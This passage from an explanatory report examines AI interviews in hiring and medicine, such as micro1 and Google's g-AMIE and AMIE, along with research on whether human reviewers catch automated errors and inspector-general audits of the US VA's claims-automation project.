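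This is plausible, but the transcripts are weaker evidence for it than the experiment is for the extra offers. The number of topics no longer clearly predicted an offer once the researchers took account of test scores and the applicant's background. A rejection can also cut an interview short. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, whereas only about 7% of the AI's interviews ended that way. Some of the AI's longer interviews may be ones that a recruiter would have stopped. Perhaps a few of those applicants turned out to be worth hiring, which would explain part of the gain even if the AI's questions were no better.

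Those 7% also make it less clear what the AI decides and what the recruiter decides. PSG invites applicants to the test only after they complete the interview, so if the AI ended a call over an unmet requirement, it came close to deciding the application, although a recruiter formally decides every one.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that a fluent conversation can still include irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking that is unrelated to the job. Speaking well is much of the job in a call centre, so PSG's recruiters had good reason to value it, but similar transcripts might mislead an employer hiring warehouse staff. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

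### When the AI also scores the interview

PSG's recruiters scored the AI's interviews themselves, but in a second pair of experiments the AI supplied the scores. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors hold positions. Its AI interviews each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs. It then rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score from 0 to 100. The AI's report links to the video and transcript, but recruiters seldom open them, so in practice they decide from the AI's scores and the CV.

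In the larger experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job. The researchers randomly sent 25,536 of them to the AI interview first, and the rest went straight to recruiters, who had only the CV and a keyword score. For the AI group, recruiters also saw a label showing who had passed a fixed threshold, which is close to a recommendation. In each group they picked 35 finalists for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group a finalist came from. The manager passed 19 finalists from the AI group and 12 from the other.

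The gap of 20 percentage points amounts to seven people. When the researchers reshuffled the group labels among the finalists thousands of times, about 15% of the shuffles produced a gap at least that large by chance. The large number of applicants does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the result depends on 70 finalists. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics strengthens the evidence, but the range of plausible effects is still wide.

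The smaller experiment is a cleaner test of whether the report helps. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, and the researchers varied only whether recruiters could see the report. Among the finalists, 46% passed the manager's interview when recruiters could see the report, compared with 29% when they couldn't. With 140 finalists, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

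Neither experiment separates the effect of the AI's questions from that of its scoring, because neither had a third group of recruiters who read the transcripts without ratings.

An independent developer, hired to check the AI's ratings, read 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI in 96% of judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. The check matters because 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. But the developer was reading answers to the AI's questions, so a candidate who knew a programming language but got a confusing question about it would look ignorant to both the developer and the AI.

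The interview also shifted work onto applicants, and a decision-maker never sees evidence about those who give up. Three quarters of those invited did not complete it, and Aka and colleagues estimate that it took about 53 hours of candidates' time for every hour it saved a recruiter. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied a different format, in which applicants record answers without an interviewer and an AI assesses them. According to Aka and colleagues, that study found that requiring such an interview reduced the share of people who continued their application by about 53% and put off women and the best-qualified applicants most.

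### Physicians who review an AI's consultation

Google has tested a medical AI that both interviews patients and drafts the decision. Its system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) holds diagnostic conversations by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a restricted version, g-AMIE, which may question patients but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

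g-AMIE first takes a general history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the history for the patient and invites corrections, a chance asylum applicants never get with the Home Office's summaries. A second AI component checks each message for medical advice before the patient receives it.

Afterwards, g-AMIE writes a four-part note covering what the patient reported, any measurements, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees all this next to the full transcript, can edit the note and the message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The assessment and plan are a recommendation, which goes well beyond a summary.

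To test the arrangement, actors played patients in 60 scripted cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to an early-career physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). Each human group had 20 people, who followed the same rules as g-AMIE, including withholding advice and writing up a note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. A separate panel of physicians rated the results.

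| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

The measure closest to pure interviewing is the share of ten listed warning signs covered in each case. g-AMIE covered 64%, and the two human groups covered 40% and 52%. Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician wouldn't be expected to cover them all. Invented or misremembered details were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder.

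These results overstate how well the AI would do against clinicians in ordinary practice. Physicians normally reason aloud with the patient towards a diagnosis, but in this study they had to avoid doing so, communicate by text, and work without training for the task. For these reasons, Vedadi and colleagues expect that the study underestimates clinicians' abilities.

The reviewing physicians' contribution to the diagnoses is also unclear. According to the panel, the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The panel considered the reviewers' decisions appropriate in just half of the g-AMIE cases, though this was still more than for either human group. The reviewers were better at removing invented details, which they could check against the transcript beside the note. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the panel and the reviewers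 partly disagreed about what a note is for, since some edits were meant to help with billing or reassure the patient. This disagreement might explain some of the 13 cases in which the panel thought the edits made the diagnoses worse.

As with micro1, a comparison is missing. No reviewer worked from the transcript and the factual half of g-AMIE's note without its diagnosis and plan. The better results could come from better questions, from the AI's medical reasoning, or from both. (How well AI diagnoses without a physician is a separate matter.)

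Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation time comes from an earlier study. Reviewing was tiring, and g-AMIE's long notes took slightly more time to review than the clinicians' notes did. In interviews, reviewers also complained that they had no flexible way to contact the patient.

### AMIE with real patients

A clinic in Boston tried AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 people who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with the patient.

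A physician watched each patient's chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it. A second physician saw the patient at the appointment, after receiving the transcript and a summary that included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers kept AMIE's treatment plan from both the patient and the physician.

The physicians who watched never had to stop a conversation. They spoke up three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek urgent help, and to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one. Someone watching live can question the patient immediately, which a reader of a transcript cannot do. But live supervision occupies a physician for the entire conversation, so it saves no labour, though it makes sense as a precaution in a trial.

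In 16 of 60 surveys, the second physician reported having had no chance to review the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records. In the other 44 surveys, physicians found the material helpful 75% of the time and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did 57% of the time. Ten of these physicians said in interviews that their appointments had shifted from gathering information to verifying it.

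The physicians who had watched the chats warned about anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first diagnosis someone suggests. Anchoring may also have inflated the study's own accuracy figures. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. But no test had confirmed that diagnosis for 52 of the 98, so the study judged AMIE against the opinion of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE seemed somewhat more accurate for these patients than for those with a confirming test. That could be because of anchoring, or because minor illnesses are easier to name and need no test. The study had no comparison group, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

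The patients were also a favourable group. They had to speak English and own a computer, and the clinic excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two people reached the chat before it emerged that their real concern was one of these, not the complaint in their record. The trial had to drop them, but finding such concerns is a good reason for a clinic to interview patients.

### What a decision-maker loses by not being there

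When an AI conducts the interview, the recruiter loses the chance to ask follow-up questions. They might read an odd answer three days later, when they can no longer ask the candidate about it.

The physician also loses an independent view of the evidence. g-AMIE picks its later questions to test its provisional diagnoses. If one of these is a strained muscle, it will ask about lifting and posture, and the transcript will fill up with the answers. Even a physician who reads every word will find a strained muscle well supported, because the provisional diagnosis determined what the patient talked about. Reading the source is the main protection against a bad summary, but it works much less well when the software that wrote the summary also conducted the interview. Human interviewers follow their hunches too, but a reviewer who gets cases from 20 clinicians sees the habits of 20 people, whereas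 if the AI has a blind spot, it may affect every transcript.

A written transcript leaves out tone of voice and hesitation, though PSG kept the audio. Losing these cues can help or hurt, because some of the impressions people form from them are informative and others are prejudiced. Less room for prejudice may be why fewer applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview. A physician who never meets the patient loses more, because they can't do a physical exam, such as pressing on the abdomen.

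In PSG's walk-in centres, where recruiters had to record interview scores, they seem to have given those scores less weight when the AI had held the interview. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 10-point higher chance of an offer when the recruiter had held the interview, but only a 7-point higher chance when the AI had. Recruiters relied more on the language test instead. If the AI's interviews carry more information, they should have counted for more. Either recruiters learn something from being present that they can't get from the transcript and recording, or they underrated good evidence because a machine had collected it. Jabarian and Henkel can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If the second is right, the gains from AI interviews could be larger than the ones they measured.

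Organisations can recover some of what is lost by letting the decision-maker talk to the person. The Boston physicians had the patient in front of them and could ask whatever AMIE had not. g-AMIE's reviewers could order a follow-up consultation but could not ask the patient a quick question. Each conversation uses some of the time the AI interview saved, so an agency has to allow for it in its targets. In Reyes's case, a two-minute call about sitting would be enough, if the caseworker notices that the software never asked about it.

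## Can a person who oversees automated decisions catch the errors?

Under human-overseen automation, the letter refusing Anna Reyes's claim goes out on Friday unless a reviewer stops it. Suppose the refusal is wrong because the software gave no weight to the surgeon's remark about sitting. To stop the letter, a reviewer has to pick her case from several hundred, find that remark, see why it matters, and be willing to change the outcome.

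The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection law within the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for oversight to work: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper calls oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes.

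### What the overseer needs

A reviewer needs enough time for each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, expresses this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If a proper check of a refused claim takes 48 minutes and the software refuses 80 claims a day, checking them all takes 64 hours, which requires eight reviewers working eight hours each. A single reviewer would have to skip most of the claims or skim all of them.

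The same paper cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. Granting is presumably the easier choice for a hurried examiner, while the easier choice for Reyes's reviewer is to leave the refusal alone.

The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the software. If the software missed the surgeon's remark, its explanation for the refusal will omit the remark too. An explanation can even make people's decisions less accurate. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing, and chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

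A second aid can help if it stays reliable when the first one fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, with one aid that highlighted aircraft at risk of conflict and another that automated more of the task. Reliable highlighting helped people notice when the more automated aid failed, but more of them missed the failure when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. A reviewer who checks the software's refusal against the same software's summary is also relying on an aid that can fail along with the decision.

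Machine help doesn't have to weaken a human check. Courts can rule for a creditor by default when the debtor never responds, but someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers whose AI assistant cited the file were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They used the assistant to examine the original documents rather than to approve a finished decision.

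According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained to spot AI failures. An experienced caseworker knows that a desk job requires sitting, while someone trained on the software might know that it handles conflicting medical entries badly. EDPS recommends showing trainees real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that this reduces automation bias. Expertise alone isn't enough to catch errors. In another experiment EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

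A reviewer with time, evidence and skill may still lack the authority to act. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally override it. But according to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

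Incentives can have the same effect without any ban. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers had set volume targets. Overseers who share their organisation's goals are also unlikely to correct errors that serve those goals. EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

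The last condition gets harder to meet as the software improves, because people who rarely see an error stop looking for one. If one refusal in 500 is wrong and a reviewer checks ten a day, they will see a wrong one about every ten weeks. Airport security addresses this problem with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A benefits agency could do the same by adding closed claims that are known to have been wrongly refused to the reviewer's list, as long as no planted decision could reach a claimant. The agency would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch.

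### What happens when automation fails

Most of the older evidence on overseers comes from simulated control rooms and cockpits, where researchers can make the automation fail and measure how operators cope. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, sum up the expected pattern as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall", meaning that more automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails.

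Onnasch and three co-authors tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the original papers rarely included effect sizes, the team ranked each experiment's conditions by how much the machine did and again by how well people performed. They counted differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau), which is +1 if each step up in automation went with better performance, −1 if each went with worse performance, and around 0 if there was no pattern.

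| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is clear. The cost after a breakdown is less certain, and the results for workload and awareness are borderline.

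The team then looked at six experiments in which the less automated version only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated one also selected an action. In these experiments, the benefit in normal operation rose to +0.68 and the loss after a breakdown grew to −0.90. The team attributes this to people losing awareness of the situation when a machine chooses the action for them. In the benefits office, the system crosses this line when it adds a recommendation to the risk score. This suggests that an agency worried about failures should let the caseworker choose.

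But only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, including the space-capsule study described earlier. A critical boundary is plausible, but on this evidence it is still closer to a hypothesis than to a design rule.

These experiments also studied breakdowns, in which the aid stopped working and the operator had to do the task by hand. A wrong decision is different because the software that refuses Reyes's claim appears to work perfectly. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, so the −0.29 is probably more relevant to her reviewer than the −0.34.

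### Do the laboratory results apply to experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants, with mixed results. Airline pilots performed better with more automation in normal operation, while air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Military personnel without expertise in the task did worse with more automation, even while it worked. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model may suit simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for it in complex plants. They also report that practitioners disagree about whether levels of automation are useful. SAE, an engineering standards body, has adopted a scale of levels for automated driving, while several airlines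 tried rigid levels and gave them up. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they handled failures.

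Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, don't accept this as a fair test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computerised system that guided crews through procedures, kept working. Good guidance might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show how the crew would cope if the guidance were wrong. The experiment also didn't measure performance in normal operation, and its awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings did show more of the predicted problems at higher degrees of automation.

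The objection about the valve seems to show decisively that the experiment doesn't refute the model. But the objection isn't enough to defend the model, because expert studies are still lacking, as Wickens and colleagues concede. They call the model's application to complex workplaces an open question.

Newer syntheses haven't settled whether overseers can catch errors. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pools 87 studies and finds that people with better awareness perform moderately better, which supports one part of the argument. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that shifts control back and forth between person and machine. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, it improved performance by roughly 0.35 standard deviations and measures of safety, including failure handling, by about 0.30. This suggests that regular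 turns at the task keep people able to step in. But Johnson's figures are approximate, and some comparison groups had no automation, so part of the gain may come from having a machine's help.

All this work also concerns machines that behave very differently from a language model. Macnamara (2026) points out that the systems in which researchers first identified automation bias followed fixed rules, while AI adapts to new input and often imitates an expert. People may defer to AI more readily for that reason. Reyes's reviewer would have to resist being swayed by fluent paragraphs in the style of a colleague, which few operators of a life-support simulator had to do.

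### An experiment with the right to adjust

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested oversight on a task closer to office work. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American high-school students had done in a national maths test. Scores were percentile ranks, so a student at 70 had done better than 70% of test takers. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

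For 108 randomly assigned participants, the estimate they received became their final answer, while the other 184 could adjust it first. Participants earned up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction but did not learn during the experiment how accurate they had been.

When participants had to hand over the prediction to either the algorithm or the other person, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting people adjust the algorithm's output raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale). An organisation that wants staff to accept an algorithm therefore has a reason to let them change its output, even if the changes don't help.

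In this experiment, the changes made the predictions slightly less accurate. Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, and their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't adjust anything. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants adjusted these slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3).

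These differences are small, and the harm of 0.6 percentiles would hardly matter in practice. It is more troubling that people changed nearly two thirds of what they saw without improving the results. An auditor who looked only at how often they intervened would have judged the oversight favorably.

However, participants had little chance of doing better. The model makes a large error when a student does much better or worse than the nine facts suggest, and participants saw only those same facts, with nothing to mark the student as an exception. Most also had no experience with American schools, and without feedback they couldn't learn when to trust the estimate. So the experiment mainly shows what happens when an overseer has authority and an incentive but no independent evidence. A caseworker who reads the surgeon's report is better placed to catch errors.

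Wrong machine output can also sway a person's judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge a series of defendants with support from a supposed AI, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements. In Sele and Chugunova's study, when participants changed an estimate, they changed it less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from a person, although the two estimates were almost identical.

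### What override rates and review times can show

Organisations seldom know whether their reviewers are right, but they can easily count how often reviewers disagree with the software. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask whether officers exercise their own judgement, but acknowledges that high agreement may also reflect trust in the tool.

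A 95% acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether officers catch the software's errors. If the software decides 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes each and gets 100 wrong, officers who accept 95% of its decisions override 50. If all 50 overrides hit errors, 50 errors remain, half as many as before. If officers pick the 50 cases at random, they correct about five errors and reverse about 45 correct decisions, which leaves about 140 errors, 40% more than before.

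An auditor therefore has to know what each review did. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes recording separately whether the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. This requires a sample of cases whose right answers the organisation knows or can establish later. An organisation that has at least measured the software's error rate can compare it with the override rate, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, suggests. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors is not catching them. The audit figure for VioGén doesn't give the error rate needed for this comparison.

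Where researchers did have something to compare with, reviewers came out badly. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites an observation of London police who used live facial recognition. Officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges make the opposite mistake, if it is one. They often override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A frequent override is no proof of good oversight, because the reviewer may be adding a bias of their own. (Child-protection workers in one American county are a notable exception, and managed to override many wrong scores.)

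Review times have a similar limit. A very short time can prove that nobody read a 300-page file, but a long one can't prove that the reader was looking for mistakes. EDPS reports that content moderators for social media companies have to assess flagged material within seconds. That may be enough to recognise a violent video, but it is hardly enough to work out whether a post is a threat or a quotation.

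How often reviewers comment is another rough measure of oversight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code review in a company where programmers normally check each other's changes. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%, and automated review took over much of the rest. Reviewers may read carefully without commenting, and better code would also attract fewer comments. Still, writing comments is the part of a review that takes effort, and it became less common. Software changes aren't decisions about people, but benefit reviewers under the same pressure could also save time by commenting less.

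### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green thinks that governments have based their rules on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that a nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions, and that the other two kinds of rule require abilities people mostly lack. In the research he reviews, people struggle to judge an algorithm's quality, tend to override it in the wrong cases, and continue to over-rely on it after training and explicit instructions to check.

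Some of this follows from the "empty cycle of oversight" described earlier, in which staff have to check an algorithm meant to improve on them. Green traces this observation to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The problem is most serious when the person and the machine have the same information, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, and much less serious when the person has information that the machine lacks.

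Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score serves a purpose only if it is allowed to change sentences, and in that case it needs to be good enough for that use. The court's doubts about the score's accuracy were a reason to examine the tool, but the court avoided doing so by appealing to judges' discretion.

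Oversight also gives the organisation someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

Green would have the main check happen before an agency adopts a system. In the first of two stages, the agency has to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm is. For the others, the agency assesses how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. If the decision needs a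 lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, they should also decide without it unless tests show that it helps them.

If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring once the system is in use. In the second stage, the public, or a body accountable to it, reviews the report and can reject the system. Green models this review on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

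This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but the tests may be less informative than Green hopes. Jamieson and Skraaning complained that laboratory results with novices predict little about experts at work. An agency could also pass an experiment run in a quiet room and then give its reviewers six minutes a case. It would have to rely heavily on monitoring, using planted errors or cases with known answers, because an override rate alone would be as uninformative as VioGén's. Waiting could also harm claimants if the existing staff make more mistakes than the software would, since those mistakes would continue while the agency gathers its evidence.

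Green's evidence has gaps too. Much of it concerns people who received a prediction or recommendation and made the final decision themselves, often in experiments with laypeople. It is less informative about reviewers who have the full file when they spot-check automated decisions. Green acknowledges that better oversight may be possible and calls this an empirical question.

### What a person can still contribute

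The best reply to Green is that an overseer can do more than catch the algorithm's errors. A person can bring in facts from outside the file, for instance by phoning the claimant. The reviewer and the machine then have different information, so the conditions under which Sele and Chugunova's participants failed no longer hold. Green himself rejects simply removing people, because he believes fair treatment requires human judgement where rules fit a case badly.

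A person can also hear appeals, which takes less time than checking every refusal because claimants do part of the searching. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims a week. At 48 minutes each, checking them all takes 800 hours. If 50 claimants appeal, reviewing their cases takes 40 hours, a normal week for one reviewer, and each appeal includes the claimant's account of what went wrong. Green objects that this leaves the work to people who have already suffered the harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. Reyes would go without money in the meantime. Appeals can therefore supplement a check before the letter goes out, but they don't catch errors in the cases of claimants who give up.

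A named official can give reasons, answer questions and order a correction, which software can't do on its own authority. That is useful even if the official is no more accurate than the machine. But this provides accountability only if the official had real power over the result; otherwise the agency has created another scapegoat. The EDPS recommends investigating a missed error as a failure of the whole arrangement, starting with why the reviewer had so many cases or such poor tools.

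These replies justify keeping people involved, but not using a system that would be unacceptable without a reviewer. EDPS agrees with Green on this. It says oversight can't repair a system that is unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, and it also wants institutional review before deployment. Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, it recommends that the organisation presume the tool is making the decisions and supervise it accordingly.

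For systems that pass such a review, EDPS suggests several ways to support the individual overseer. One is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the software's answer, when the case isn't urgent. The agency can then see how often the answer changed the reviewer's mind. Another is to add a second reviewer. Someone who sees the first reviewer's decision can question it but may also be swayed by it, so two independent judgements protect better against a shared mistake, though they take twice as much reviewer time.

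An agency that can't check every case can check a sample. EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that it doesn't protect people outside the sample. A random sample may also contain very few members of a small group for whom the software works badly. EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the software's output is uncertain. In Reyes's case, a rule that sends every file with conflicting medical evidence to a reviewer before Friday would protect her better than a random check of one letter in fifty.

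## What happened in government agencies that use both arrangements?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Canada's immigration department both use some software that prepares cases for staff and other software that decides some cases, or parts of them, by itself. Official auditors have examined several of these systems in everyday use.

### Summary sheets for blood-pressure claims

The VA pays monthly compensation to veterans whose illness or injury comes from their military service. It rates the severity of each condition from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and pays more for higher ratings. A veteran whose condition gets worse can ask for an increase. Traditionally, one employee collects the medical evidence and a caseworker then sets the rating.

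In December 2021 the VA began to automate evidence collection for one type of claim, a request for a higher rating for high blood pressure. It chose this condition because the rating criteria are objective, and it started at one office in Boise, Idaho. The software searched treatment records for blood-pressure readings and medicines and compiled them into a summary sheet in the veteran's electronic folder. The caseworker still chose the rating and, according to a note on the sheet, had to check the sources the software had not covered.

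The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) covers the first 183 claims. Inspectors drew two random samples of 30 and found faults in 28 of the 60 sheets. Some sheets lacked readings or medicines that were in the records. One listed several oxygen levels as blood pressures and dated a reading to 1902, almost 58 years before the veteran was born. Others left out the circumstances of a reading, so the caseworker couldn't tell whether a high number came from a routine visit or an emergency room. The software had no access to a system that displays records from the military and from private doctors.

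These are errors of collection, extraction and lost context, like those a language model can make, but this software was a rules-based search engine with text recognition. The project's managers told the inspectors that they had changed the search rules and suggested checking later claims. In the sample of later claims, 17 of 30 sheets were faulty, compared with 11 of 30 in the first sample. Chance could explain the increase, but there was no sign of improvement.

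In one case, a missing blood pressure reading seems to have changed the decision. The rating depends on the "predominant" blood pressure, meaning the most common or prevailing one. The sheet showed two readings, one of them high enough for an increase. A third reading from the same day, too low for an increase, was in the treatment records but not on the sheet. The caseworker apparently counted only the two on the sheet and granted the increase. The Home Office's asylum pilots used vetted summaries, so they could not have detected an error like this.

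### Sixteen wrong decisions

The VA Office of Inspector General judged 16 of the 60 ratings wrong (27%), eight in each sample. It mainly blamed the guidance project managers had given caseworkers, not the sheets.

In December 2021, a manager emailed the Boise office that a single reading was enough to decide a claim if it fitted the other evidence and the veteran had not been in distress at the time. But the VA's manual required three readings when a veteran had a medical exam for such a claim. Caseworkers told the inspectors that they would decide the same claim differently depending on whether it was part of the project. One caseworker denied an increase based on one reading, without ordering an exam that might have supported the increase.

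Staff inside the VA disagreed about whether deciding a claim from one reading was an error. The agency's lawyers wrote in December 2022 that the law allows it, while its medical staff considered one reading insufficient. In January 2023 the offices involved agreed to require three readings for everyone. Staff then reviewed 35 automated claims that caseworkers had decided from one reading and found that 27 needed correcting. The 27% error rate therefore partly reflects a standard that the VA clarified only after caseworkers had made the decisions.

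The guidance is also hard to separate from the sheets. One of the project's goals was to avoid unnecessary exams, and a sheet with a single reading can help avoid an exam only if one reading is enough. The lawyers thought the risk was small because caseworkers had to review all the evidence meticulously, whatever the sheet contained, but a caseworker who does that gains little from the sheet.

The VA ran into the same difficulty when it replied to the inspectors. It objected to a recommendation to tie checks on the sheets to checks on the decisions, arguing that there was "no direct link" between the tool and the accuracy of decisions. If so, better sheets wouldn't improve decisions either, yet the project was meant to support accurate decisions. The VA also explained that, after early tests, it no longer expected a complete summary, only a tool that would find as much of the evidence as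 the technology could.

The inspectors did not sample similar claims that caseworkers had decided without a sheet, so nobody knows whether 27% is better or worse than usual.

### How an internal check reached 100%

In 2022 the VA's quality staff reviewed 167 of the 183 claims, and the project reported that the sheets were 100% accurate. A contractor later examined 37 sheets and found errors in all of them.

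According to the VA, the quality staff had noticed problems and passed them on. But the project counted a problem as an error only if the automation logic was faulty, so software that followed its search rules exactly but missed half the readings would count as accurate. Project documents had noted problems with the sheets as early as January 2022, yet the managers did not question the perfect score. By the time the contractor reported a year later, the VA had extended automation to 56 more diagnoses and eight offices.

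The decisions got even less attention. The VA's routine quality checks, which sample claims at random nationwide, had covered three of the 183 and found no errors. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because even with an error rate of 27%, three random claims would all be correct about 40% of the time.

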